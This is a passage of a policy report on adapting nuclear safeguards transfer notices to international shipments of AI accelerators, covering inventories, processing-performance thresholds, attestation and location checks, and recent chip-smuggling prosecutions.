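| 2025 draft agreement (proposal) | International inspectorate, 14 days before the transfer | Both states coordinate with the inspectorate | Yes, the inspectorate | Both states coordinate on receipt, with no deadline | Yes, to observe the transfer |

BIS officers visit foreign buyers to check on exported goods, but they need the host government's cooperation. Neither of the American rules in force ties such a visit to a particular shipment.

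Among the rules in force, only the nuclear system requires notice to an international body and gives that body's inspectors a right to examine a shipment before it leaves. The draft agreement would copy both features, but not the separate import notice or transit matching. No chip rule or proposal has an equivalent to the nuclear rule that adds up small shipments over three months.

The ban on delaying a shipment also exists only in the nuclear system, where the receiving state usually has to account for the material. No country keeps such accounts of AI accelerators for an international inspectorate. If an American official is worried about where a shipment will end up, the safest time to act is therefore before the chips leave.

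## What would an advance notice for a batch of AI accelerators have to contain?

An advance notice for a batch of AI accelerators would have to list each device's serial number and the shipment's total computing performance. It would also have to specify where companies will pack and install the devices, and which state is responsible for them on each day of the journey. Companies in the supply chain probably hold most of this information already. But countries lack declared inventories of accelerators, and without those an inspectorate could not tell which stock a shipment came from or added to.

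The table pairs the main terms of the nuclear notice with possible equivalents for AI accelerators. Equivalents marked "illustrative" are adapted from the nuclear rule, not taken from a law or a published proposal.

| Nuclear notice | Equivalent for accelerators | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Material already under safeguards | Finished accelerators in the state's declared inventory | Inventory: Scher and colleagues. Starting with finished accelerators: illustrative |
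| More than one effective kilogram, including smaller shipments within three months | More than 3.2 million units of total processing performance to one state within three months | Figure: an American rule. Its use here and the three months: illustrative |
| Quantity and composition | Model, number, processing performance and memory | BIS's licence conditions of January 2026 |
| Batch and containers | Serial numbers, device identities and rack numbers | Serial numbers: Scher and colleagues. The rest: illustrative |
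| Material balance area | Declared site | Scher and colleagues |
| Two weeks before packing | Two weeks before packing | 14 days before the transfer: Scher and colleagues. Counting from packing: illustrative |
| Transfer of responsibility | Acceptance by the operator at the declared site | Illustrative |
| Place and date of unpacking | Places and dates of unpacking and installation | Illustrative |

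### Why the inventory comes first

Under paragraph 62 of the IAEA's model agreement, a state must send a first report on all its safeguarded nuclear material within 30 days after the end of the month in which the agreement enters into force. The IAEA builds an inventory from this report, and inspectors may check it. Every later export or import changes this inventory. If a state reports exporting more than it ever declared, its book inventory becomes negative, and the IAEA points this out in its half-yearly statement.

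Suppose a data centre in state B receives 720 accelerators, and inspectors later count 5,720 there. The total is right if state B had declared 5,000 before the delivery. Without that declaration, the inspectors learn very little, because the other 5,000 could be old stock or smuggled goods.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) makes the same point about American export controls. Inspectors can confirm that the right chips are at a site only if they have a record of which chips should be there. Without one, they can still expose a buyer whose building is obviously too small for the chips it bought.

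Building the inventory would be a large job. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reports that millions of AI chips are already in use and that no central body seems to have tracked them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI identified the buildings that house only about 3 million chips, or 15 percent of the world total, though it looked only for large data centres. A transfer notice would require knowing where the chips are as well as who owns them, because a company with a million chips can move 720 of them to another country without changing its total.

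Scher and colleagues would look for existing chips partly through chip makers' and server builders' sales records from the previous few years. These records show the first buyer but not where smugglers later took the chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) is more optimistic about a census based on chip makers' records. Most data-centre chips belong to a fairly small number of multinational companies, so the census could cover the great majority of them. Perfect coverage would be much harder, partly because a government could press companies to falsify their records.

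An incomplete inventory would still be useful if it listed serial numbers, because a state would then have to explain any undeclared device that was found later. With only a total, no one could tell whether a particular device had been counted.

The inventory also needs regular updates, since accelerators break. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 accelerators at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, a site with 100,000 accelerators would replace about 450 a year, and some would go abroad for repair. The draft by Scher and colleagues counts broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction, which is sensible because a state could otherwise declare working chips broken.

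The draft's 90-day updates are probably too infrequent to compare with individual shipments. The nuclear deadline for reporting inventory changes, 30 days after the end of the month, would be better, and companies that scan serial numbers could probably report much faster.

### Which object the notice should cover

A chip factory makes many processor dies on one silicon wafer. Another plant joins the working dies with stacks of fast memory to form packaged accelerators. Server builders mount these on boards, put the boards into servers and the servers into racks. Control could begin at any of these stages.

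In the draft by Scher and colleagues, monitoring begins when factories make the processor dies and memory, and continues through packaging, testing and assembly. Starting this early makes stockpiling harder, because a rule limited to finished accelerators would miss stocks of components. Huawei stockpiled dies and high-bandwidth memory before American controls took effect, according to IFP, an American think tank.

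Two weeks' notice for every shipment of dies would be excessive, though, because dies may cross several borders during production and are of little use for AI before packaging. Under the nuclear rules, states report uranium concentrate after it has crossed the border and owe advance notice only for purer material. States could likewise report shipments of dies and memory afterwards, and give advance notice only for accelerators that have been packaged, tested and given serial numbers.

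This starting point is practical because few companies are involved. TSMC, a Taiwanese chip manufacturer, dominates the packaging of leading accelerators, and only three firms make high-bandwidth memory, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a registry of individual chips to nuclear material accountancy and describes the registry as easier to enforce because manufacturing is concentrated.

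The accounts should treat the packaged accelerator as the item, and the server and the rack as containers. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, for example, is a rack with 72 accelerators in 18 removable trays. If a notice listed only ten racks, someone could take four accelerators out of one tray and still deliver ten racks. The rule also has to define what counts as one accelerator. Each accelerator in this rack combines two dies, so without a definition a seller could report 72 or 144 per rack.

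A batch could be all the accelerators of one model in a delivery. The notice would give the model and the number of accelerators, then list each one's serial number and rack. The list should also include each device's public key, so that inspectors can later check its identity electronically. The matching secret key must stay inside the chip.

Serial numbers on labels are not enough. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment in which American prosecutors accused three men linked to the server builder Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The scheme allegedly involved dummy servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers to deceive inspectors.

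Accelerators are still much easier to account for than uranium powder. They can be counted individually, so a complete count should match the records exactly. Serial numbers also avoid the most common problem in transit matching, since the exporter and importer can both read the same number from the device.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a registry that would also record each chip's past owners and declared use. A record of past owners would help investigators trace a diverted chip. The declared use is less suitable for a transfer notice, because a cloud company's customers can change every day.

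### Adding up different accelerators

Basing the threshold on total processing performance (TPP) rather than the number of accelerators would avoid treating an old, slow model like a new, fast one. TPP is the American measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes.

BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) already adds up this measure across a shipment. It lets companies send limited numbers of advanced chips to most countries without a licence, but not to China or others under an American arms embargo. An exporter must notify BIS before any shipment with a combined TPP of 3.2 million. The Commerce Department said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the wider rule containing this exception, but the rule is still legally in effect, according to the law firm Pillsbury's analysis of a May 2026 decision by the Government Accountability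 Office.

The table uses 3.2 million as an illustrative threshold. The speed figure for the GB200 comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, and the one for AMD's MI325X comes from the technology site Tom's Hardware.

| Accelerator | Trillion operations per second (16-bit) | TPP | Number needed to exceed 3.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 203 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,300 | 20,800 | 154 |
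| Nvidia GB200, per accelerator | 2,500 | 40,000 | 81 |

A shipment of 100 H100s and 100 MI325Xs would need a notice because their combined TPP of 3.66 million exceeds the threshold, although neither group does alone. A single GB200 rack has a TPP of 2.88 million and falls just below the threshold, like the single fuel assembly in the earlier nuclear example.

TPP has several weaknesses that the effective kilogram does not share. The most serious is that it does not measure memory. The H100 and H200 have practically the same TPP. They use the same processor die, but the H200 has more and better memory and runs finished AI models faster, according to IFP.

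The H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, shows how large the error can be. Its processing power is less than a sixth of the H200's, according to CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank. But ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* reports that it can generate text 20 percent faster than an H100 on some workloads. A shipment of 1,000 H20s would therefore stay below 2.7 million and need no notice, even though it could generate as much text on those workloads as 1,200 H100s.

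A chip's measured performance also depends on the bit length of the numbers it processes. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* estimates an American lead over China of between 21 and 49 times in computing power produced in 2026, depending partly on whether the calculation uses 4-bit or 8-bit performance. Multiplying speed by bit length corrects for this only if halving the length exactly doubles the chip's speed. A rule therefore has to specify which number format to use when measuring performance.

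States would also have to review a TPP threshold regularly. Developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of computing, so a fixed threshold would slowly become too lenient. A plutonium threshold doesn't have this problem, because a kilogram of plutonium is as useful for a weapon today as it was in 1972.

The notice can reduce the memory problem by listing memory capacity, memory bandwidth and the speed of connections between chips, as BIS requires in licence applications under its January 2026 rule. The threshold could also include memory. Scher and colleagues would require monitoring for any cluster that exceeds either the combined performance or the combined memory of 16 H100s.

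The right threshold depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. They calculate that 16 H100s would need two years for such a run, using 8-bit numbers at half their maximum speed. On the same assumptions, 203 H100s would need about 58 days, and ten GB200 racks less than a week. A threshold of 3.2 million would be too high for their treaty, though it might suit an agreement concerned only with very large data centres.

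### Who holds the information

No single company knows everything that belongs in the notice. The last three rows of the table are based on the records that Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking.

| Stage | Company | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging and testing | Chip designer and its contractors | Model, performance, serial number, device identity |
| Server assembly | Server builder | Which accelerators are in which rack, and when and where packing will take place |
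| Sale | Seller | Purchase order, invoice, buyer, declared use |
| Transport | Carrier | Air waybill or bill of lading, tracking data |
| Delivery | Warehouse or data centre | Receiving report, inventory, map of the racks |

But these records do not automatically reach the same company. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia and others from server builders such as Dell or Lenovo. Distributors usually sell to resellers, and there are many small resellers around the world. When a chip ships, the server builder may therefore know only the distributor, not the final data centre.

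*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that producers, sellers and resellers all report transfers to a registry. The duty to give advance notice should fall on the company that sends the accelerators across the border, because it controls the packing and already has to name a destination for customs. The company would report the shipment to its national authority, which would check the information and notify the inspectorate.

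**The declared site.** Instead of a material balance area, the notice would name a factory, warehouse, repair shop or data centre that the state has declared, with a boundary where the operator records every accelerator going in or out. A distributor with no final customer yet could send the accelerators only to a declared warehouse. Moving them later to a data centre in the same country would be a domestic transfer, and moving them to another country would require a new notice if the shipment exceeded the threshold.

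A large data-centre campus could count as a single site, but the inventory should list each accelerator's hall and rack. Otherwise inspectors looking for one serial number might have to search through 100,000 devices.

American law does not yet guarantee that such an inventory exists. The general record-keeping rules for exports do not cover inventory logs, according to Avellar and Grunewald, but foreign data centres in BIS's programme for approved operators must keep them and report twice a year. Extending that duty to all declared sites would be one of the easier changes.

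The companies that build, sell, own and operate a rack can be in four different countries. The nuclear rule avoids this complication by making one state responsible at a time. For accelerators, responsibility could pass from the exporting state to the importing state when the operator accepts the delivery at the declared site. The owner's nationality would not matter, because only the state where the data centre stands can send in inspectors.

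A state's responsibility under the notice would be separate from a company's liability under export law. Nvidia and the server builders are generally not liable for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they know the reseller intends to divert them. The state would have to account for the chips until another state accepted them, even if a reseller had sold them on without its knowledge.

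### Is two weeks' notice realistic?

Sellers may change the customer for a batch shortly before packing. American rules can force them to, because licensed sales to China must not delay orders from American customers. A seller might therefore have to fill a new American order with accelerators already set aside for China. Failed tests and unfinished data centres could cause similar changes elsewhere.

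Two weeks' notice still seems feasible for complete racks. The buyer has to prepare space, power and cooling, so the parties should know the destination well before packing. Two weeks would be harder for single servers or loose boards that a distributor sells from stock, though many of these orders would be too small to need a notice.

The notice could leave some details open, as the nuclear one does. Two weeks before packing, the exporting state would have to give the model, the expected number of accelerators, the packing site and the destination. The final list of serial numbers could follow on the day of packing, because the server builder may replace a faulty accelerator during the last tests.

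If the seller switches to another declared site in the same country after giving notice, a correction should be enough. If the accelerators will go to a different country, the seller should treat this as a new transfer and restart the two-week notice period. An exception for urgent orders would be reasonable, but unlike the nuclear exception, it should set a minimum notice period of perhaps three working days.

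If a rack meant for a foreign buyer goes to a customer in the exporting country instead, the state would only need to cancel the notice. Frequent cancellations would waste inspectors' time, and a state could use them to test how the inspectorate reacts. The inspectorate should keep cancelled notices on file and track how often each exporter cancels.

### Ten racks from order to installation

Suppose a server builder in state A sells ten GB200 racks to a cloud company in state C. The cloud company will own the racks, and a data-centre operator in state B will run them. States A and B have both declared their inventories and use the illustrative threshold of 3.2 million. They also use the nuclear deadlines for notice, which are two weeks before packing and seven days before unpacking. The companies sign the contract on 15 January.

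The ten racks contain 720 accelerators with a combined TPP of 28.8 million, nine times the threshold. The table shows the two notices under the original plan. The reference number and site codes are invented.

| Information | Export notice from state A | Import notice from state B |
|---|---|---|
| Latest arrival of the notice | 1 March | 15 March |
| Shipment reference | A-0417 | A-0417 |
| Model and number | GB200, 720 accelerators | Same as export notice |
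| Total processing performance | 28.8 million | Same as export notice |
| Containers | 10 racks in crates that can take seals | 10 racks in crates |
| Identifiers | Provisional list of serial numbers and device identities; final list on 15 March | Reference to state A's list |
| Other state and site | State B, data centre B-12 | State A, factory A-3 |
| Owner and operator | Cloud company in state C; operator in state B | Same as export notice |
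| Transport | Aircraft and truck | Aircraft and truck |
| Packing | 15 March, hall 2 of the factory | No field |
| Dispatch | 17 March | No field |
| Arrival | 19 March, at the data centre | 18 March, in state B |
| Transfer of responsibility | 19 March, at the data centre | 19 March, at the data centre |
| Unpacking | No field | 22 March, hall 4 |
| Installation | No field | 2 April, hall 4 |

The shared reference, which the nuclear forms lack, makes the two notices easy to match. The exporter would have to send it to the importer with the order documents.

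On 10 March, the server builder finds a coolant leak in one of the ten racks and has to split the delivery. It can still pack nine racks on 15 March, with 648 accelerators and a combined TPP of 25.92 million. It plans to pack the tenth on 20 April and ship it on 22 April. State A must report the change immediately, and state B's import notice should list nine racks.

The tenth rack shows a gap in the nuclear wording. Paragraph 92 adds up only successive shipments that are "each of less than one effective kilogram". If this condition applied to accelerators, the first nine racks would not count towards the total, because they were shipped together and exceed the threshold. The tenth rack, at 2.88 million, would be the only small shipment. The original notice already covered this rack, but if the cloud company had ordered it separately in late March, state A would not have had to announce it.

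A better rule for accelerators would count every shipment to the same state within any three months, whatever its size. State A would then have to give separate notice of the tenth rack by 6 April, two weeks before packing. If the data centre planned to unpack it on 27 April, state B's notice would be due by 20 April.

Spacing out shipments would still avoid the notice requirement, but sending ten racks one at a time would take over two years. That delay would hurt a buyer of accelerators more than a buyer of uranium, because accelerators are typically used for only a few years and the first rack would be ageing by the time the last arrived.

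Splitting the order among countries would be easier. One rack from each of four countries would bring in 11.5 million TPP without advance notice. BIS's exception deals with a similar problem by counting deliveries from all exporters toward a single limit of 26.9 million TPP a year for a buyer, including its parent company. An import rule could likewise count shipments from all countries together, since the importing state knows about all of them.

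**The receipt.** The operator accepts nine crates on 19 March. When it unpacks them on 22 March, it reads the serial number of every accelerator and does not copy the exporter's list. State B might then send this receipt:

- **Reference:** A-0417, first part
- **Accepted:** 19 March, data centre B-12
- **Expected:** 648 accelerators in nine racks
- **Found:** 648 accelerators in nine racks
- **Serial numbers:** 647 match; one listed accelerator is missing, and one unlisted accelerator is present
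- **Location:** hall 4, installation planned for 2 April

The number is right, but one accelerator is not the one state A listed. The factory probably replaced a faulty device and forgot to update the list. State A can check this by looking in the factory's repair store for the device with the missing serial number. If it isn't there, the inspectorate can ask about that specific device. A receipt with only a total would not have revealed that it was missing.

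The next table shows the accounts if the factory started with 2,000 accelerators and the data centre with 5,000, and neither had any other deliveries. The tenth rack arrives on 24 April.

| Date | Factory in state A | In transit | Data centre in state B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 March | 2,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 7,000 |
| 17 March | 1,352 | 648 | 5,000 | 7,000 |
| 19 March | 1,352 | 0 | 5,648 | 7,000 |
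| 22 April | 1,280 | 72 | 5,648 | 7,000 |
| 24 April | 1,280 | 0 | 5,720 | 7,000 |

The installation date has no equivalent in the nuclear forms, but inspectors would need it. Avellar and Grunewald point out that estimating a chip's location from the time it takes to answer a signal works only once the chip is running and connected to a network. For the first nine racks, that would be 2 April at the earliest, 16 days after they left the factory.

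## How could a notice for AI accelerators be checked against the hardware?

Inspectors could check a notified batch of AI accelerators at the factory, again at the data centre, and periodically once it is running. Newer accelerators can already prove their identity electronically, but proving their location is harder and works only after installation. No international body did any of this in 2026, so the procedure below combines existing tools with the nuclear rules.

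The example uses the original delivery plan, from before the coolant leak split the delivery. It covers ten GB200 racks with 720 accelerators in total. Under this plan, the server builder in state A packs the racks on 15 March. The operator in state B accepts them on 19 March, unpacks them on 22 March and installs them on 2 April.

### Before the racks leave the factory

The best time to check the accelerators' identities is during the server builder's final tests, because the racks are running then. In a procedure called attestation, inspectors send each accelerator a random challenge, the accelerator uses its secret key to answer, and the inspectors check the answer against the public key listed in the notice. An answer recorded during an earlier test would not fit the new challenge.

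Someone also has to vouch for the public key. A technical guide from Nvidia describes a chain of certificates for its network switch trays. Nvidia's root certificate authenticates an intermediate certificate, which authenticates one for each manufacturing facility, and the facility's certificate authenticates the individual device. If accelerators use a similar chain, inspectors don't have to trust the server builder, but they do have to trust the chip maker. In a treaty between the United States and China, each side might suspect the other of pressing its chip makers to issue false certificates. Inspectors would then probably want to be present when the factory registers the keys.

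Attestation is quick enough to cover all 720 accelerators in the batch. One request to Intel's attestation service can cover up to eight Nvidia accelerators and returns a result for each, so 90 requests would be enough.

However, attestation shows only that 720 genuine accelerators responded during the tests, not that workers later packed the same 720 into the crates. Inspectors therefore also need to look at the hardware during packing and read serial numbers. Reading every number could mean pulling out all 180 trays, so they would probably read only a sample.

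**How large a sample?** Suppose that 36 of the 720 accelerators, or 5 percent, are missing or are not the ones on the list. Inspectors who choose devices at random overlook the problem only if every device they choose is one of the 684 correct ones. For a sample of *n* devices, the calculation is:

chance of noticing = 1 − (684/720 × 683/719 × 682/718 × …), with *n* fractions in the brackets

| Devices checked | Wrong or missing devices in an average sample | Chance of noticing at least one | Chance of noticing none |
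|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 65% | 35% |
| 60 | 3 | 96% | 4% |
| 100 | 5 | 99.6% | 0.4% |

Increasing the sample from 20 devices to 60 makes detection much more likely, while going from 60 to 100 adds little. A sample of 57 is enough for a 95 percent chance of detection. But if only one device is wrong, a sample of 60 has just an 8 percent chance of including it.

Inspectors could save work by choosing whole trays, since 15 trays hold 60 accelerators, whereas 60 chosen individually would be spread over about 53 trays. But they would lose much of the assurance if the 36 wrong devices filled nine complete trays, because checking 15 random trays would then find the problem only 55 percent of the time.

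The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise every wrong device they check. If they overlook half of them, the chance that a sample of 60 exposes a wrong device falls from 96 to about 79 percent. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend screening by serial number first, then confirming by attestation of a powered-on chip.

The racks have no power for 18 days after packing, so attestation is impossible during that time and the check would have to rely on seals. Seals are a mature technology in nuclear safeguards, with more than 23,000 in place at nuclear facilities according to Scher and colleagues, and putting one on a crate would require no new technology.

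Inspectors could also seal the racks, so that nobody can remove a tray without leaving traces. A seal on the crate would be useless for the 11 days between 22 March, when the operator opens the crates, and 2 April, when it installs the racks. The operator would need permission to break a rack seal early, for example to repair transport damage.

### On arrival

When the operator unpacks the crates, inspectors compare the seals with their records and look for damage, as they would with uranium cylinders. If the seals are intact, they can count the racks and accept the factory's serial numbers for now. If a seal is broken, they should read all 72 serial numbers in that rack.

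The second attestation will usually have to wait until installation, because these racks need the data centre's power and liquid cooling to run. On 2 April the inspectors send new challenges to all 720 accelerators and compare the answers with the notice and with the first attestation. They should connect their own equipment to the racks in hall 4, because an answer received over the internet proves only that a device exists, not that it is in the hall.

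If all 720 respond, the right accelerators have arrived, regardless of what happened to the crates in transit. This is stronger evidence than the IAEA gets from an import report, in which the importer copies the exporter's weights. If only 719 respond, the other one may have failed in transit, so the inspectors need to find it before they conclude anything.

Attestation was a commercial product in 2026. Nvidia offers it as part of Fleet Intelligence, a service that monitors large numbers of its accelerators and compares each device's measurements with reference values. According to Converge Digest, the attestation feature supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB200, and the newer Vera Rubin generation. It does not support older Hopper chips, such as the H100, which can attest through other services. An inspectorate would therefore have to use several systems for a data centre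 with both older and newer chips.

### Once the accelerators are running

A successful check on 2 April doesn't show where the accelerators will be in June. The cheapest way to track them is to time their replies to a server at a known location. The server sends a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server measures the delay. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives four milliseconds after the challenge was sent can be at most 600 kilometres away. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that distance estimates from several servers can be combined to locate the chip.

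A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow reply is much weaker evidence that it is far away, because a busy network also causes delays. The method is too imprecise to identify a building and may not even identify the country if the data centre is near a border. Still, it is harder to spoof than a GPS tracker or an internet address, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

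Researchers have built a rough prototype for the H100. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chips' internal software would cost less than $1 million and the network of servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. These costs are small compared with the price of the accelerators.

Estimates of when the method will be ready differ. Avellar and Grunewald expect it to take about a year, while a 2025 paper, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated two to four years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls the software version feasible in the near term but says versions with strong protection against tampering still need research. Nvidia's plans support the shorter estimates for software. TechInformed, citing Reuters, reports that, starting with its Blackwell chips, the company will estimate locations from the time chips take to communicate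 with its servers.

Data-centre operators choose whether to install Nvidia's software, however, so one with something to hide could decline. A treaty or an export licence would have to make installation compulsory.

Avellar and Grunewald compare signal delay with other ways to check accelerators after delivery. "New" in the last column means that nobody uses the method to enforce export controls yet.

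| Method | How it works | Effectiveness | Access needed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal delay | Servers measure how long chips take to answer | High | Not invasive | New |
| Return request | The operator has 24 to 48 hours to send in a device that inspectors choose by serial number | High | Relatively invasive | New |
| On-site inspection | Inspectors read serial numbers and test whether devices work | High | Invasive | Established |
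| Live video | Fixed cameras or staff show inspectors the racks | Medium | Relatively invasive | Relatively established |

The high rating for signal delay seems generous, since Avellar and Grunewald themselves warn that a capable adversary could falsify the timing. They would combine the method with a register of where each chip belongs. Signal delay looks most useful for alerting inspectors to sites they should visit.

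Return requests are an attractive alternative because inspectors don't have to travel. A device that arrives by the short deadline was probably already in the country. In a GB200 rack, though, the operator would probably have to remove a whole tray to send in one accelerator. Avellar and Grunewald suggest lending the operator a replacement.

All these methods check accelerators that somebody has declared. Avellar and Grunewald write that the IAEA's early focus on declared facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme before 1991. An inspectorate would need other sources to find undeclared accelerators. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes Ramli's method of searching for hidden supply chains in ordinary customs data.

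### Repairs, returns and resale

Serial numbers would avoid most of the batch-name mismatches that complicate nuclear transit matching. If two data centres reported the same serial number, it would also be obvious that at least one report was wrong.

The remaining errors would come mostly from events after delivery:

- **Repairs:** A repair shop may put a working chip on a new board. The label then changes but the chip's secret key does not. The inventory needs both identifiers and has to record which chip is on which board.
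- **Replacements:** The data centre in state B has 5,720 accelerators after the delivery. At the replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, it would replace about 26 of them annually, and each replacement changes the list.
- **Returns:** Faulty devices travel back to the manufacturer a few at a time, usually below any threshold for advance notice. If state B removes one from its inventory and state A forgets to add it, the device disappears from the accounts.
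- **Resale:** A sale alone should not count as a transfer, because accelerators can change owners without moving.

Replacing faulty devices would often cause false alarms. If an operator did not update its list for a year and inspectors then checked 60 random devices, they would find at least one wrong serial number in about 24 percent of inspections, even if nobody had diverted anything. Inspectors would soon get used to harmless mismatches and could miss a real diversion that looked the same. Operators should therefore report each replacement within days and keep the faulty device until the inventory records its destination.

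### Measuring the chip itself

Inspectors can weigh a cylinder of enriched uranium and measure its radiation without trusting its label, but a chip's serial number and secret key are assigned by its manufacturer. Timing a standard calculation on the chip comes closer to an independent measurement. This test would expose a device that does not work or is much slower than the one described in the notice, but it could not distinguish two accelerators of the same model.

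Uranium poses the opposite difficulty. One kilogram at 4.95 percent enrichment is interchangeable with another, so a measurement shows what the material is, but not whether it is the same material that left the factory.

Researchers are trying to identify chips by their physical differences. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) points out that the protections around Nvidia's secret keys are not designed to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip, and proposes a fingerprint that does not depend on a key.

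A fingerprinting program makes the many processing units on a chip race to increase the same counter. Tiny manufacturing differences affect the order in which the units reach it, and that order is the fingerprint. The program starts from a number called a seed, and each seed gives a different fingerprint. Inspectors would record the fingerprints for many seeds before the chip is sold, then later ask for the fingerprint from a recorded seed they had not yet used in a check.

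Tee and Happel tested 24 Nvidia H200s, running each chip ten times with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in total. They identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time from a single run, and every time when they used the better of two runs.

The result is promising, but picking the right chip out of 24 is far easier than picking it out of millions. The test also did not establish whether a fingerprint stays the same after transport or at a different temperature. Timing is another problem if inspectors want to use fingerprints to check location, because one run takes about 2.9 seconds and a variation of 0.1 percent would add about 435 kilometres to the uncertainty about the chip's distance. For the next few years, fingerprints are therefore more likely to help inspectors who are next to the rack than those checking remotely.

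### Three diversion cases

Recent prosecutions give some idea of which checks matter. Most of the details are allegations that no court has yet decided.

The largest case is against three men linked to the server builder Super Micro. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. In August 2025 Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer's premises, but prosecutors say these were non-working replicas (EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026)). One of the men has pleaded guilty to four counts, according to AsiaOne's *Super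 Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Another has pleaded not guilty, and the third is at large.

A two-sided notice would probably not have raised suspicion at first, because the servers did go to Southeast Asia and the export and import reports would have matched. Neither report would have revealed the onward shipment to China unless someone had declared it. Attestation after installation would almost certainly have exposed the scheme, because a replica has no key with which to respond. Inspectors would also have known from the installation date in the notice when to expect those responses.

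In the second case, a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* says that he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. The shipping papers misdescribed the goods and their recipients.

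Notices would not have revealed these shipments. Someone who gives customs a false description would not announce the same goods to an inspectorate, and the recipients had no reason to report them either. The domestic inventory would have been more likely to reveal the diversion. If the seller had been required to report every accelerator it delivered inside the United States, inspectors could have looked for the devices at the buyer's declared site and found them missing.

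In the third case, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in August 2026, including an Nvidia manager and two people from Super Micro. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that 74 servers with Nvidia's B300 accelerators reached China, of which 50 went through Indonesia, eight through Japan and Hong Kong, and 16 directly. Another 56 servers never left Taiwan.

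For the servers that went through Indonesia, the most useful step would have been the check after installation, as in the Super Micro case. For the 16 direct shipments, the most useful step depends on what the exporter would have declared. If the exporter had named another country in the notice, the missing receipt from that country would have exposed the false destination. If the exporter had given no notice, only Taiwan's inventory could have helped.

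The eight servers sent through Japan might not have needed advance notice. If each held eight accelerators about as fast as those in a GB200 rack, their combined processing performance would be about 2.6 million units, below the illustrative threshold of 3.2 million. Japan would still have had to report the servers afterwards.

In the Taiwanese case, according to the prosecutors, company staff must visit any customer buying more than eight such servers, yet employees of the companies involved are among the accused. An inspectorate with its own staff would not depend on people who want the sale to go through.

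In response, the US Commerce Department announced in November 2026 that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States, according to EconoTimes. Licensing lets officials refuse a doubtful buyer, but it does not show where the servers are a month after delivery.

### Trade secrets, security and remote use

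Chip makers and cloud companies could object that the notices would reveal who their customers are, how their prices are likely to affect demand and how large their next data centre will be. The IAEA handles similar information under its confidentiality rule, and an inspectorate for accelerators would need a rule at least as strict. The inspectorate would need only each device's identity and approximate location, which is much less than the industry's own software collects. Fleet Intelligence, for example, gathers data on power, temperature and network traffic, which might show how hard a customer's machines are working.

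A foreign government may be less worried about the inspectorate than about Nvidia, whose servers would receive the location data. An independent network of servers would address this concern, though somebody would have to pay for it and Nvidia would have to let it communicate with the chips.

The security objection is more serious, because operators fear that a channel for checking a chip could also be used to disable it. Some researchers want that power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* discusses chips that stop working without regular authorisation, which would let the supplier switch off a diverted batch. Nvidia says its location software contains no such switch, according to Wccftech. Converge Digest reports that the program on the customer's machines can only read data and that its source code is public. Buyers can inspect that program, but they still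 have to trust the chip's internal software. An agreement could reduce the fear by limiting inspectors to location checks and excluding remote shutdown.

A list of the world's accelerator locations would also interest military planners. Large data centres are hard to hide, so the list would add little about them, but it could reveal smaller or more sensitive sites. The inspectorate could leave the details of halls and racks on site, as long as inspectors can consult them during a visit.

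The remaining objection is that no notice would record a company renting accelerators in another country over the internet. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation that found some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. A notice system would cover the chips that were shipped abroad, but not computing time that a customer rented on chips in an American data centre.

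How much remote access matters depends on the purpose of the agreement. If the aim is to deny a particular country computing power, it is a large gap that transfer notices cannot close. Avellar and Grunewald propose separate audits of how much capacity cloud companies give each customer, a new method that they rate as moderately effective. If the aim is to limit dangerous training runs, the gap is smaller. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors monitor what the chips are doing at the data centre, wherever the customer is. To do that, inspectors first need to know where the chips are.
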